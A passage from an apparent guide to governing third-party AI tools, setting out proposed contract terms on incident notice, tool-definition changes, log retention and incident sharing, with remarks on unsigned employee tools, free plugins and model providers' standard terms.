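A publisher that discovers a break-in may have no legal duty to tell the operator if the attacker took tokens or source code but no personal data. The operator can add that duty to the contract. In *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises businesses to include transparency obligations in their purchasing agreements. In the EU, a publisher that handles personal data for the operator must already have a contract that requires it to help with data breaches.

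The support company proposes these terms to the mail sender's publisher:

| Matter | Proposed term |
|---|---|
| Incidents | The publisher notifies the operator within 24 hours of suspecting unauthorised access to the operator's data or tokens, even if it has not confirmed the cause |
| Changes | The publisher gives 14 days' notice of any change to a tool definition, with the old and new text; for urgent security fixes, it gives notice the same day |
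| Logs | The publisher records the operator's trace identifier with every call, keeps the logs for 90 days and supplies matching entries within one working day |
| Preservation | The publisher stops deleting relevant logs as soon as the operator asks |
| Subcontractors | The publisher imposes the same duties on any company that handles the operator's data |
| Sharing | The operator may give the technical facts of an incident to authorities and to other customers |

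The word "suspecting" matters most in the table, because a publisher that has to report only confirmed incidents can investigate for weeks while a thief uses the operator's token. Reporting suspected incidents will produce many false alarms, and publishers may object to this, but the operator can revoke and replace a token in minutes.

The sharing term is easy to forget. Many software contracts have a broad confidentiality clause, and without an exception the publisher could try to stop the support company from warning others about version 3.3.0.

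Contracts don't cover tools that employees sign up for on their own. A Vercel employee had connected Context AI's product without an agreement between the two companies, so Context AI had no contractual duty to notify Vercel. The developer of a free package won't sign a contract either. For such plugins, the operator can subscribe to the project's security announcements and keep its own copy of everything the plugin returns.

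Large model providers rarely negotiate with small customers, so the support company has to work with the standard terms. It looks up how long the provider keeps prompts and answers, where the provider announces incidents and how to ask the provider to preserve records, and adds this information to its inventory. An employee then checks that the provider's security notices go to an address somebody reads at weekends.
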